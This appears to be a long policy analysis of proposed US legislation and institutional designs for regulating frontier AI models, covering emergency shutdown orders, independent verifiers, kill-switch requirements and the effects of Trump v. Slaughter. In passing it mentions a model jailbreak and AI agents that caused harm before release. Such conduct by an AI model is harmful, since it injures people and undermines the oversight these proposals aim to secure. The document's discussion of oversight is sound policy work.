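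The July bill narrows the definition of catastrophic risk by requiring the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, a requirement the June draft didn't have. A thousand small break-ins that together cost $1 billion might have counted under the June draft but wouldn't under the July bill. But the July definition includes a model that helps someone develop a "cyber weapon" by providing assistance that isn't publicly available, so it could cover a criminal who gets an exploit from a model and carries out the attack personally. California's SB 53 seems to leave that case out.

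### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into tiers by the computing power used for their models and by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier would also have to meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
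| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly audit; register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive the reports and license the independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess developers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't call for a Senate vote. Part of a subtitle in the June draft covered CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI, so CAISI would still have no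 statute of its own if that bill passed.

An IVO could see a developer's unredacted records and question its staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it planned to address any recommendations, and the IVO would have another week to judge whether the plan was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

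An IVO would judge whether a developer reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is reasonable but very hard to apply consistently. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a license, so two IVOs could disagree about the same model even if neither made a mistake.

The bill sets no penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendation. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report and might provoke an emergency order, but it could otherwise release the model. This is close to OpenAI's June blueprint, except that private assessors would do much of the work OpenAI wanted CAISI to do.

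The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This protects small companies by preventing the regulator from extending the law to them. But if better methods let a lab build a dangerous hacking model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring that lab under the law.

### An emergency order, step by step

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop or limit its work on a model, its release of the model, or its own use of it. The procedure in the July bill would work like this:

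1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there isn't time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, share the information behind the order, and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
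3. The provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must replace it with a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the D.C. Circuit. A judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

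Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

This would be a clear improvement on the letter Anthropic received on June 12, which gave no specific reason and offered no hearing. Congress would also get a copy of each order within three days. But courts would have almost no role at first, when a developer needs them most. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a judge could hear only claims that this part of the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional.

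The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 18 days. Under FRONTIER, a Secretary could impose a similar shutdown, let it lapse after 45 days, and never have to defend it before a judge. The Secretary couldn't repeat the shutdown without materially different facts. A company that thought officials were punishing it for criticizing them might not fit the exception for constitutional claims, because it would be challenging one order rather than the law itself. If so, it would be worse off than under export law, where courts can hear such a claim from the start.

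The link between testing and restrictions is also weak. The Secretary would have to attach a technical assessment to a final order only if the Secretary had already published methods that bear on the finding, so a Secretary who had published none could issue the order without an assessment. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who is meant to provide the expertise, but would not have to follow the advice.

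The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed the procedure.

This clause probably wouldn't have prevented the June 12 letter, though. Commerce relied on rules about foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, and government lawyers could argue that the letter had nothing to do with imminent catastrophe. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, they would have had little choice but to argue this, because a few known software flaws wouldn't have met FRONTIER's standard. Officials would therefore have the most reason to use other laws when their safety argument was weakest.

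FRONTIER would let the government act first and defend its decision later, whereas the draft that Anthropic circulated in October would have required officials to persuade a court beforehand. Acting first seems right when a model could immediately help someone shut down hospitals, but it is also a good reason to let a judge review the order within days.

### Trahan's revision

By early December, Rep. Lori Trahan had released a revised FRONTIER Act that would no longer override stronger state laws. The July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from her office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of that ban.

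Obernolte, who had praised the original for its "clear rules of the road", is not formally a sponsor of the revision, although Trahan says the two are still talking. His office's July announcement had presented a uniform national standard as one of the bill's main benefits, so they may be discussing that standard.

In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of safety advocates had asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and ARI (2026). Trahan's revision includes outside assessment and leaves room for states, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

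### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to the coalition's list. Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Jacobs's office calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline*, 2026).

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

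The draft would also cover how fast companies develop new models. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. With these powers, CAISI could influence access long before a release by limiting which models companies can build.

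All this would need far more skilled staff than CAISI has. IFP estimates that CAISI's budget is already far too small for the work the administration has given it. Placing a government evaluator in a lab who can't keep up with its engineers might be worse than having none, because the company could still point to the government's presence as reassurance.

Most of the bill wouldn't take effect until 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, which would be fast, most of the rules would start in September 2028. By comparison, Mythos Preview, the model that set off this dispute, was less than eight months old when the sponsors released their draft. But the Secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, so the government could stop a model long before it had standards for judging models.

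FRONTIER wouldn't necessarily be faster. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs and would then have to license at least one. The largest developers would have up to a year after that to hire one. If everyone used the full time, independent assessment would also start more than 18 months after the bill became law.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by the Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in the strict sense, requiring developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. As in FRONTIER, independent verification organizations would assess the models.

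Hashim and colleagues are only partly right that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Officials are known to clear early users, but they are not known to have cleared any public releases since July. MONITOR would turn an occasional and disputed practice into a rule for every advanced model.

If officials don't act, a developer can launch under FRONTIER but would normally have to wait under a licensing law like MONITOR, unless Congress adds a deadline after which approval is automatic. A badly funded regulator would therefore do too little under FRONTIER and hold up too much under MONITOR, including tools that water utilities and hospitals need.

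A developer might still prefer a formal refusal to an informal request, because it can normally challenge an agency's refusal in court. OpenAI had no order to challenge when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6. If courts treat models as speech, MONITOR would also have to satisfy *Freedman*.

Requiring approval has also had bipartisan sponsors. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a testing program in the Energy Department. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers would have had to meet the program's safety criteria before selling an advanced system. One stated purpose of the bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), was to give Congress test data on which to base later regulation.

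The table compares the July text of FRONTIER with the two December proposals. A dash means Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover the point.

| | FRONTIER (July text) | SAFE AI (December draft) | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | Developer, except in an emergency | Developer, unless the Secretary of Commerce blocks it | New regulator in Commerce |
| What triggers review | Developer's size and computing power; reports at least every six months | Planned deployment, internal or external | Planned release |
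| Who tests | IVO hired by the developer | Government evaluators inside the company | IVO |
| Is approval needed? | No | No license, but models must meet federal standards | Yes |
| Emergency power | Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days and then renewable 90-day periods | Secretary of Commerce | Government can block dangerous models |
| Appeal | Hearing in Commerce, then federal court | Sponsors promise due process | – |
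| State law | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports (dropped in the revision) | States can go further | Stronger state laws survive |
| Funding | Developers pay registration fees and hire their own IVOs | – | – |
| Start date | Emergency power at once; most developer duties after about a year; IVOs later | Emergency power almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months | – |

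### Kill switches, self-improving AI and a ban

Other bills each address one part of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced it on July 23, the same day as FRONTIER. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

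The technical requirement would fill a gap, since an order to stop a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out. Developers could meet it much more easily for a hosted model than for one whose weights are public. A strict version could make it impossible to release powerful open-weight models legally, which might settle the dispute over such releases even without an explicit ban.

The Kill Switch Act could also conflict with FRONTIER. FRONTIER's July text allows other laws to authorize restrictions over an imminent catastrophic risk only if those laws expressly refer to its emergency section. If Congress passed both bills without fixing this, a developer told to shut down by Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power to give that order.

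The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems research and develop later AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Officials' power to limit self-improvement would come from SAFE instead.

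The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Reason wrote in November that the ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits. Depending on how regulators interpret those traits, the department could end up deciding access to existing models. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

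### Who would get a model first?

Most of this legislation is about whether a model is safe enough to release, but in 2026 officials and companies spent at least as much effort deciding which organizations should get early access. A regulator can approve a model for release without taking a position on whether banks or rural hospitals should get it first.

FRONTIER comes closest to dealing with early access, but only indirectly. An emergency order could apply to particular people, groups, uses or channels of access. The Secretary could therefore keep a dangerous model off the public market while hospitals and software companies continued to use it. But the Secretary could only take access away, and couldn't make a developer give a water utility early access.

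The July text would also give the Under Secretary some information about early access. Giving a model to outside partners would normally count as deploying it, as it does under California's SB 53, so the developer would have to publish a report at that point. The report would not have to name the partners. If the partners had to keep the arrangement confidential for security reasons, the developer could send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

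Under FRONTIER, changing how people can access an existing model can also matter as much as releasing a new one. Publishing the model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it could require a new risk assessment and another public report.

If giving a model to trusted partners counts as deployment under SAFE and MONITOR, government evaluators would have to test the model before defenders could start work. Hashim and colleagues describe no rule in either bill for choosing those defenders. A regulator that can refuse a release could easily suggest early users in private, and a developer waiting for approval would have good reason to follow those suggestions. MONITOR could therefore give officials more influence over the lists of early users they already clear, without making those lists more public.

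FRONTIER's July text wouldn't end the program under Executive Order 14409 either. Companies join the program voluntarily, at least on paper, and officials choose partners to protect critical infrastructure, so the clause on emergency restrictions probably wouldn't apply. Congress could pass any of these bills without changing much about who gets access first.

### The bills' prospects

These bills have very little time left, because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by then. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that Stan described as imposing a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Ten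 days later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a disclosure bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

Democrats take control of Congress in January and will then chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote. The sponsors of FRONTIER's revision and of MONITOR are Democrats, as are two of SAFE's three sponsors. Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

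Each bill has a different weakness. The July version of FRONTIER had three Republican sponsors, but it overrode state laws that many safety advocates want to keep. Trahan's revision protects those laws but no longer has Obernolte as a sponsor, at least for now. Of the three bills, only SAFE currently has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. MONITOR would impose the most control over releases and is the least likely to win support from an administration that says it doesn't grant approval for them.

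Democrats may also hesitate to give this administration more power. All three bills rely on the Commerce Department, which sent the June 12 letter. The White House has reportedly asked the department's AI testing staff to report to it informally. A Democrat who distrusts the department's current leaders might still vote for a strong regulator, but would probably insist on faster court review than FRONTIER offers, or on a delay that lets the next president appoint the regulator's first leaders. Even without such a demand, an 18-month wait from early 2027 would last until around mid-2028, about six months before the next president takes office.

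### What Congress can do without an AI law

Congress can find out how officials are making access decisions now without passing any of these bills. A committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and from January the committee chairs will be from the opposition party. The White House withheld 30 records from Protect Democracy under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law doesn't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress. The White House could still claim executive privilege, and the dispute might take months. But 28 of those records are messages to AI companies, so a committee could ask the companies for their copies.

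At hearings in early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take over. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. That committee oversees export controls, so a senator could ask him about the Fable 5 letter then, before any new law or the change of control.

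Congress can also use the annual spending bills, which are much harder to veto than a standalone AI bill because the government can't run without them. Congress could give CAISI the budget the White House requested for 2027, or considerably more. It could also attach conditions, such as barring agencies from spending money to clear trusted partners until they have published the criteria. That condition would affect who gets a model first more than anything in FRONTIER's July text.

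Finally, appropriations committees often use their written reports to tell agencies to provide information by a set date. These instructions usually aren't legally binding, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committees decide next year's budget. A committee could ask how many names officials removed from companies' partner lists and which kinds of organizations were left out. It could also ask the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to check the answer.

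## What kind of body could make the decision?

All three leading bills in Congress would give the Commerce Department power over releases. In 2023, a more independent regulator was one of the most popular ideas. In May of that year, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that year, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing by an "independent oversight body". Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed that idea before Congress (Wilf-Townsend 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*). By 2025, the same senators had proposed a testing program in the Energy Department. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled out most of the independence that the 2023 proposals relied on.

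The companies now largely accept the idea of an outside body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all propose bodies that set standards, certify compliance and can limit access to models that are too dangerous. They disagree about who should run these bodies.

At least five kinds of body could make the decision: a bureau inside Commerce, an independent commission with several members, a panel of national security agencies, private verifiers that the government licenses, and a self-regulatory organization (SRO). An SRO is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members while a government agency supervises it.

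### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A statute allowed presidents to fire FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court had upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections. On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* 6–3.

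The majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, that anyone who exercises that power must therefore answer to the president, and that officials only really answer to someone who can fire them. Chief Justice Roberts found that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues them in federal court. An AI commission that licensed models would almost certainly do at least the first two. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes a broader test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Ordering a company not to release its product would clearly meet that test.

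Roberts also doubted that independent agencies had ever escaped politics. He thought that officials whom the president can't fire tend to become more subservient to Congress, and that voters can't tell whom to blame. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, replied that Congress had been creating such agencies since 1887 and that the majority never explained why only monetary policy deserved an exception.

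That exception is for the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The Court relied on the history of the early national banks, and an AI regulator has no predecessor that old. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, or bodies that only investigate and inform. In the National Law Review's view, Congress has little room to protect investigative bodies.

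Congress can still indirectly make a commission harder for the president to control. Berry (2026), in *Supreme Court Ends the Ninety-Year Experiment of Independent Agencies*, lists three surviving limits: the Senate must confirm new commissioners, the president can't fill empty seats with acting commissioners, and many statutes cap each party at a bare majority of seats. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that needs at least one minority-party vote.

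These limits can prevent action but can't guarantee good decisions. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to act. The president could fire both opposition members, leaving three who couldn't act. If developers needed approval before release, every launch would stop and they would press the president to fill the seats. But if models could launch unless the commission objected, a president who wanted no regulation could get it by leaving the seats empty. Party caps don't prevent this. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had three Republican members and no Democrats, which its statute allows. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation predicts that challenges to party caps and quorum rules will come next.

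After *Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of three of the five options:

| Form | Who appoints and removes its leaders | Expertise and money | Speed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau in Commerce | President appoints, often with Senate consent; president can fire | Civil servants; appropriations or fees | Hours in an emergency | Political superiors overrule it |
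| Commission | President appoints with Senate consent; president can now fire | Its own career staff; appropriations or fees | Slower, because members must vote | Empty seats, or members who fear dismissal |
| National security panel | Cabinet officials who serve the president | Intelligence and defense agencies; their existing budgets | Weeks to months | Disagreements go to the president |
| Licensed verifiers | Private owners; government can revoke the license | Specialists at market pay; developers' fees | Quick to test, but an official must still act | Leniency toward paying clients |
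| Self-regulatory body | Its own board, partly elected by members | Industry staff; a levy on industry | Quick to test, slow to make binding rules | Protects its members |

### A bureau inside Commerce

A bureau would be the easiest to set up because CAISI already exists. Sexton expects its authority to fit well with that of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. A single official can also act within hours, as Commerce did on June 12. That speed is useful in an emergency, but a secretary could also use it to punish a company.

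The FDA is a bureau of this kind within the health department. In December 2011 its commissioner concluded that an emergency contraceptive was safe to sell without a prescription to buyers of any age. Kathleen Sebelius overruled her, becoming the first health secretary to publicly overrule an FDA commissioner. In April 2013 a federal judge threw out Sebelius's decision as "politically motivated".

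The judge could compare the secretary's reasons with the FDA's because the FDA had put its scientific conclusion on record. The same practice would help at the Commerce Department. If CAISI had to record its findings before anyone restricted a model, a secretary could still ignore them, but there would be evidence of it. Correcting the secretary's decision took 16 months, though, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then.

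Commerce also exists partly to promote American industry. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) acknowledges this but argues that it matters less after *Slaughter*, because any regulator's attitude will now follow the party in power. But Commerce's promotional role still seems to matter, because even under a president with no strong views on AI, a department that measures its success by exports has a reason to approve a model.

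### An independent commission

Congress faced the same conflict with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety until 1974, when Congress moved safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Energy Department now promotes nuclear power. The NRC has up to five commissioners, who approve each reactor before it operates.

President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), without waiting for the *Slaughter* decision. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes an agency that was already overwhelmed by new reactor designs and a new statutory mission, and that now answers to a president who wants faster licensing. It warns that the NRC may start to rubber-stamp applications.

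The essay's most useful warning for AI concerns the companies. For decades the NRC was so cautious that much of the industry relied on it to decide what was safe, and many firms lost the skills to analyze risks themselves. If the regulator now weakens, few people are left to catch its mistakes. The leading AI developers do test their own models today. A licensing system could gradually erode that work if managers came to treat federal approval as proof of safety, so a commission would do well to require a developer's own analysis before starting its review. (The essay's prediction of more nuclear accidents is still only a prediction, and excessive caution has costs too.)

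A commission still has some advantages over a bureau. Its members have to vote, and they can publish dissents. A president who wants a different result may have to fire commissioners openly, but can pressure a bureau chief in a private call. Commissioners who expect to be fired for dissenting may not dissent, however. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* argues that the hope of a truly independent agency was gone long before the ruling.

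### A national security panel

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The Treasury chairs it, and other members include the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. Intelligence agencies assess the threat from each buyer. A similar panel for AI could use classified information from the start, and its member agencies already employ people with clearances. The officials who built the secret August framework are a rough version of such a panel.

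CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation. If it sends a case to the president, the president has 15 more. If open-weight models were only four months behind, a 105-day review of a frontier model would use up most of a defender's head start. Companies also often withdraw and refile a difficult case, which restarts the review period.

The panel's larger weakness showed in Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, announced in December 2023. A year later the panel told President Biden that its members couldn't agree on whether the risks could be managed, and he blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the deal in June. Nippon Steel had offered better terms by then, including a special share that gave the government a veto over some corporate decisions, but the change of president clearly mattered a great deal.

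A panel of agencies that answer to the president can gather information well, but it can't settle a serious disagreement without him. Trump's advisers disagreed about frontier AI before the June order, so an AI panel would probably send its hardest cases to him. It might still advise some other body well.

### Licensed private verifiers

Wilf-Townsend argues that *Slaughter* makes private verifiers more attractive. Even before the ruling, the usual argument for verifiers was that a private firm can pay market salaries and change its tests quickly. Officials also have a harder time directing a firm's daily work if they only review its license every few years. A verifier could also give the public a second expert opinion, which the public lacked during the Fable 5 shutdown.

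But verifiers have a reason to please whoever pays them. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported less pollution than there was. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

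The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the largest developers hire their own IVOs, much as the factories in Gujarat hired their auditors. Commerce could easily fix this by collecting the fees and assigning the verifiers itself. The small size of the market would be harder to fix. If five large developers support three or four verifiers, each developer would know that taking its business away could ruin a verifier.

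The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated safety work to industry for decades. Boeing's own employees certify parts of its aircraft on the agency's behalf. During development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software roughly four times as much power to move the plane's tail as the company had originally described, and some of the FAA engineers reviewing the plane didn't learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived potential "undue pressure".

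The FAA kept its legal power to refuse Boeing's plane but lacked the information that would have led it to do so. A verifier of AI models would therefore have to tell the government about important changes as they happen, since a developer may add tools or weaken safeguards after the main tests. An outside firm should be more independent than Boeing's own staff, but it would depend just as much on what the developer chose to show it.

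In Sexton's comparison of CAISI and IVOs, CAISI would be more exposed to White House interference, while IVOs might become rubber stamps. Sexton also finds a gap in how current bills use IVOs. Under FRONTIER, neither an IVO nor an official has to decide whether to block a model before its public release.

In a markup of OpenAI's June blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private assessors are worth creating. She argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors. Her argument is persuasive for pre-release tests. The case for private auditors is stronger for routine checks of a company's records and security, which need less classified information and resemble auditors' existing work. Connecticut has created a pilot program for state-approved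 verifiers, which may soon provide some evidence from practice.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American stockbrokers. It is legally a private nonprofit, but it can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and the SEC can approve, change or veto its rules. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a similar body for frontier AI, funded by the leading labs. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, according to Fortune (2026). The administration considered a similar plan, but it was unclear what tests it would require, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

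FINRA's history shows why the board matters. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many popular stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the dealers' association, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police them. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement and give outsiders at least half its board seats.

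FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas would keep a similar majority for AI and require each independent candidate to win support from both groups. Only the board could remove its members, so the president couldn't fire them. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its government supervisor could write one instead. Without that threat, companies might write one easy set of rules and stop.

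An AI version of FINRA would be much smaller. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, so no single broker can dominate it. A frontier AI body might have six or eight members, each with a large share of the votes and the budget. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that rent out computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. That is a good solution to the budget problem, but each member would still have a large share of the votes. Rivals might scrutinize each other closely, as Thomas expects, or they might agree to go easy on one another.

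The legal objection may be more serious. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its officials exercise executive power without the appointments the Constitution requires. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, is making the same argument in a pending case. Courts haven't accepted it, but they have become less comfortable with private regulators. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the D.C. Circuit concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case.

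According to an article from the Cato Institute, a private AI regulator that can keep a model off the market needs close government supervision to survive a court challenge, but that supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays its supporters want to avoid. The SEC, for example, can take up to 240 days to decide on a FINRA rule it has doubts about. Close supervision also weakens Thomas's claim that the board would be independent, because a president who can't fire the board could still fire the officials who approve its rules and budget.

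### Splitting the work

Congress could divide the work among several of the five bodies. One could test models, a second could decide what to do about the results, and a third could hear appeals.

The main reason to separate testing from deciding is that the two require different judgments. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a bank's network, but they have no special insight into whether a two-week delay is worthwhile when water utilities are waiting for the same model. If one office does both, its staff may be tempted to adjust the measurement to fit the decision they want. Separating the two also ensures that another institution knows when an official overrides the testers.

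Separation has already gone wrong in AI, though. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that companies build models, outside evaluators check them and can warn of problems, and somebody else has the authority to stop a model, with no structure connecting the three. The paper defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while that still makes a difference. By that definition, OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI very little control. Khan also criticizes the blueprint for relying on an evaluator that can't block a release.

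A split system needs a rule that forces the second body to respond to the first. For example, a sufficiently worrying test result could require a named official to restrict the model or explain in writing why not, within a few days. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want proof that a model can be stopped, since a stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The deciding body could run a yearly drill in which a developer actually shuts off outside access to a model.

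The testers' independence may also depend on how much the law relies on their findings. A body that only measures and reports has some chance of fitting within the room *Slaughter* left for bodies that investigate and provide information. If its findings automatically blocked a model, a court would probably say it was exercising executive power, and the president could fire its leaders. Congress could protect the testers more firmly by placing them in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and doesn't answer to the president. But intelligence agencies might then share less with them, and committee chairs might pressure them.

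The Cato article would let competing private groups develop tests and carry out audits, but only a public agency could use coercive powers such as suspending a release or imposing a penalty. That division is sensible and would probably help in court. The article would also divide the work by subject, with separate private bodies for cyber and biological risks under different agencies. This seems less suited to general-purpose models, because the same model may be capable in both areas, and someone would still have to decide what to do if one body cleared it and the other didn't.

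Since 1970, three federal bodies have divided the work of regulating workplace safety. An institute studies hazards, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets and enforces rules, and a three-member commission hears employers' appeals. The commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and still couldn't decide cases two years later. For AI, a stalled appeal could keep a model off the market or leave a dangerous one on it, depending on the initial decision.

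A special appeals tribunal might also be vulnerable to pressure from the president. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) asks whether even the Tax Court can remain an independent arbiter after *Slaughter*. Ordinary federal judges have life tenure, so the president can't fire them. They know less about AI than a specialist panel would, but they are now the safer choice if the appeal is meant to catch political interference.

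### Staff and money

Existing bodies give a wide range for what this might cost. These are rough figures for 2025:

| Body | Work | Staff | Yearly budget | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licenses and inspects reactors and nuclear materials | 2,800 | $950 million | Industry fees |
| FINRA | Polices brokers | Over 4,000 | Over $1 billion | Industry fees |
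| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Inspects the auditors of listed companies | 900 | $400 million | Fees on listed companies and brokers |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Investigates accidents, with no power to regulate | 400 | $145 million | Appropriations |

A frontier AI body could be smaller than any of these because it would oversee so few companies. If eight developers each released four important models a year, and each review took 15 testers six weeks, the 32 reviews would require 2,880 person-weeks of work, or about 65 full-time testers. Another 65 people would design tests and run secure computers, and 40 would handle legal work, decisions and administration, for a total of 170. At $300,000 each, including benefits and overhead, they would cost $51 million a year. Computing and secure facilities would add another $50 million, bringing the budget to about $100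 million.

These inputs are guesses, but the result is close to other estimates. Sexton, the America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act all call for at least $100 million a year for CAISI, and IFP estimated that CAISI's full workload would cost $84 million. A budget of $100 million spread over 32 reviews is about $3 million per model, less than the FDA charges a company to review a typical new drug.

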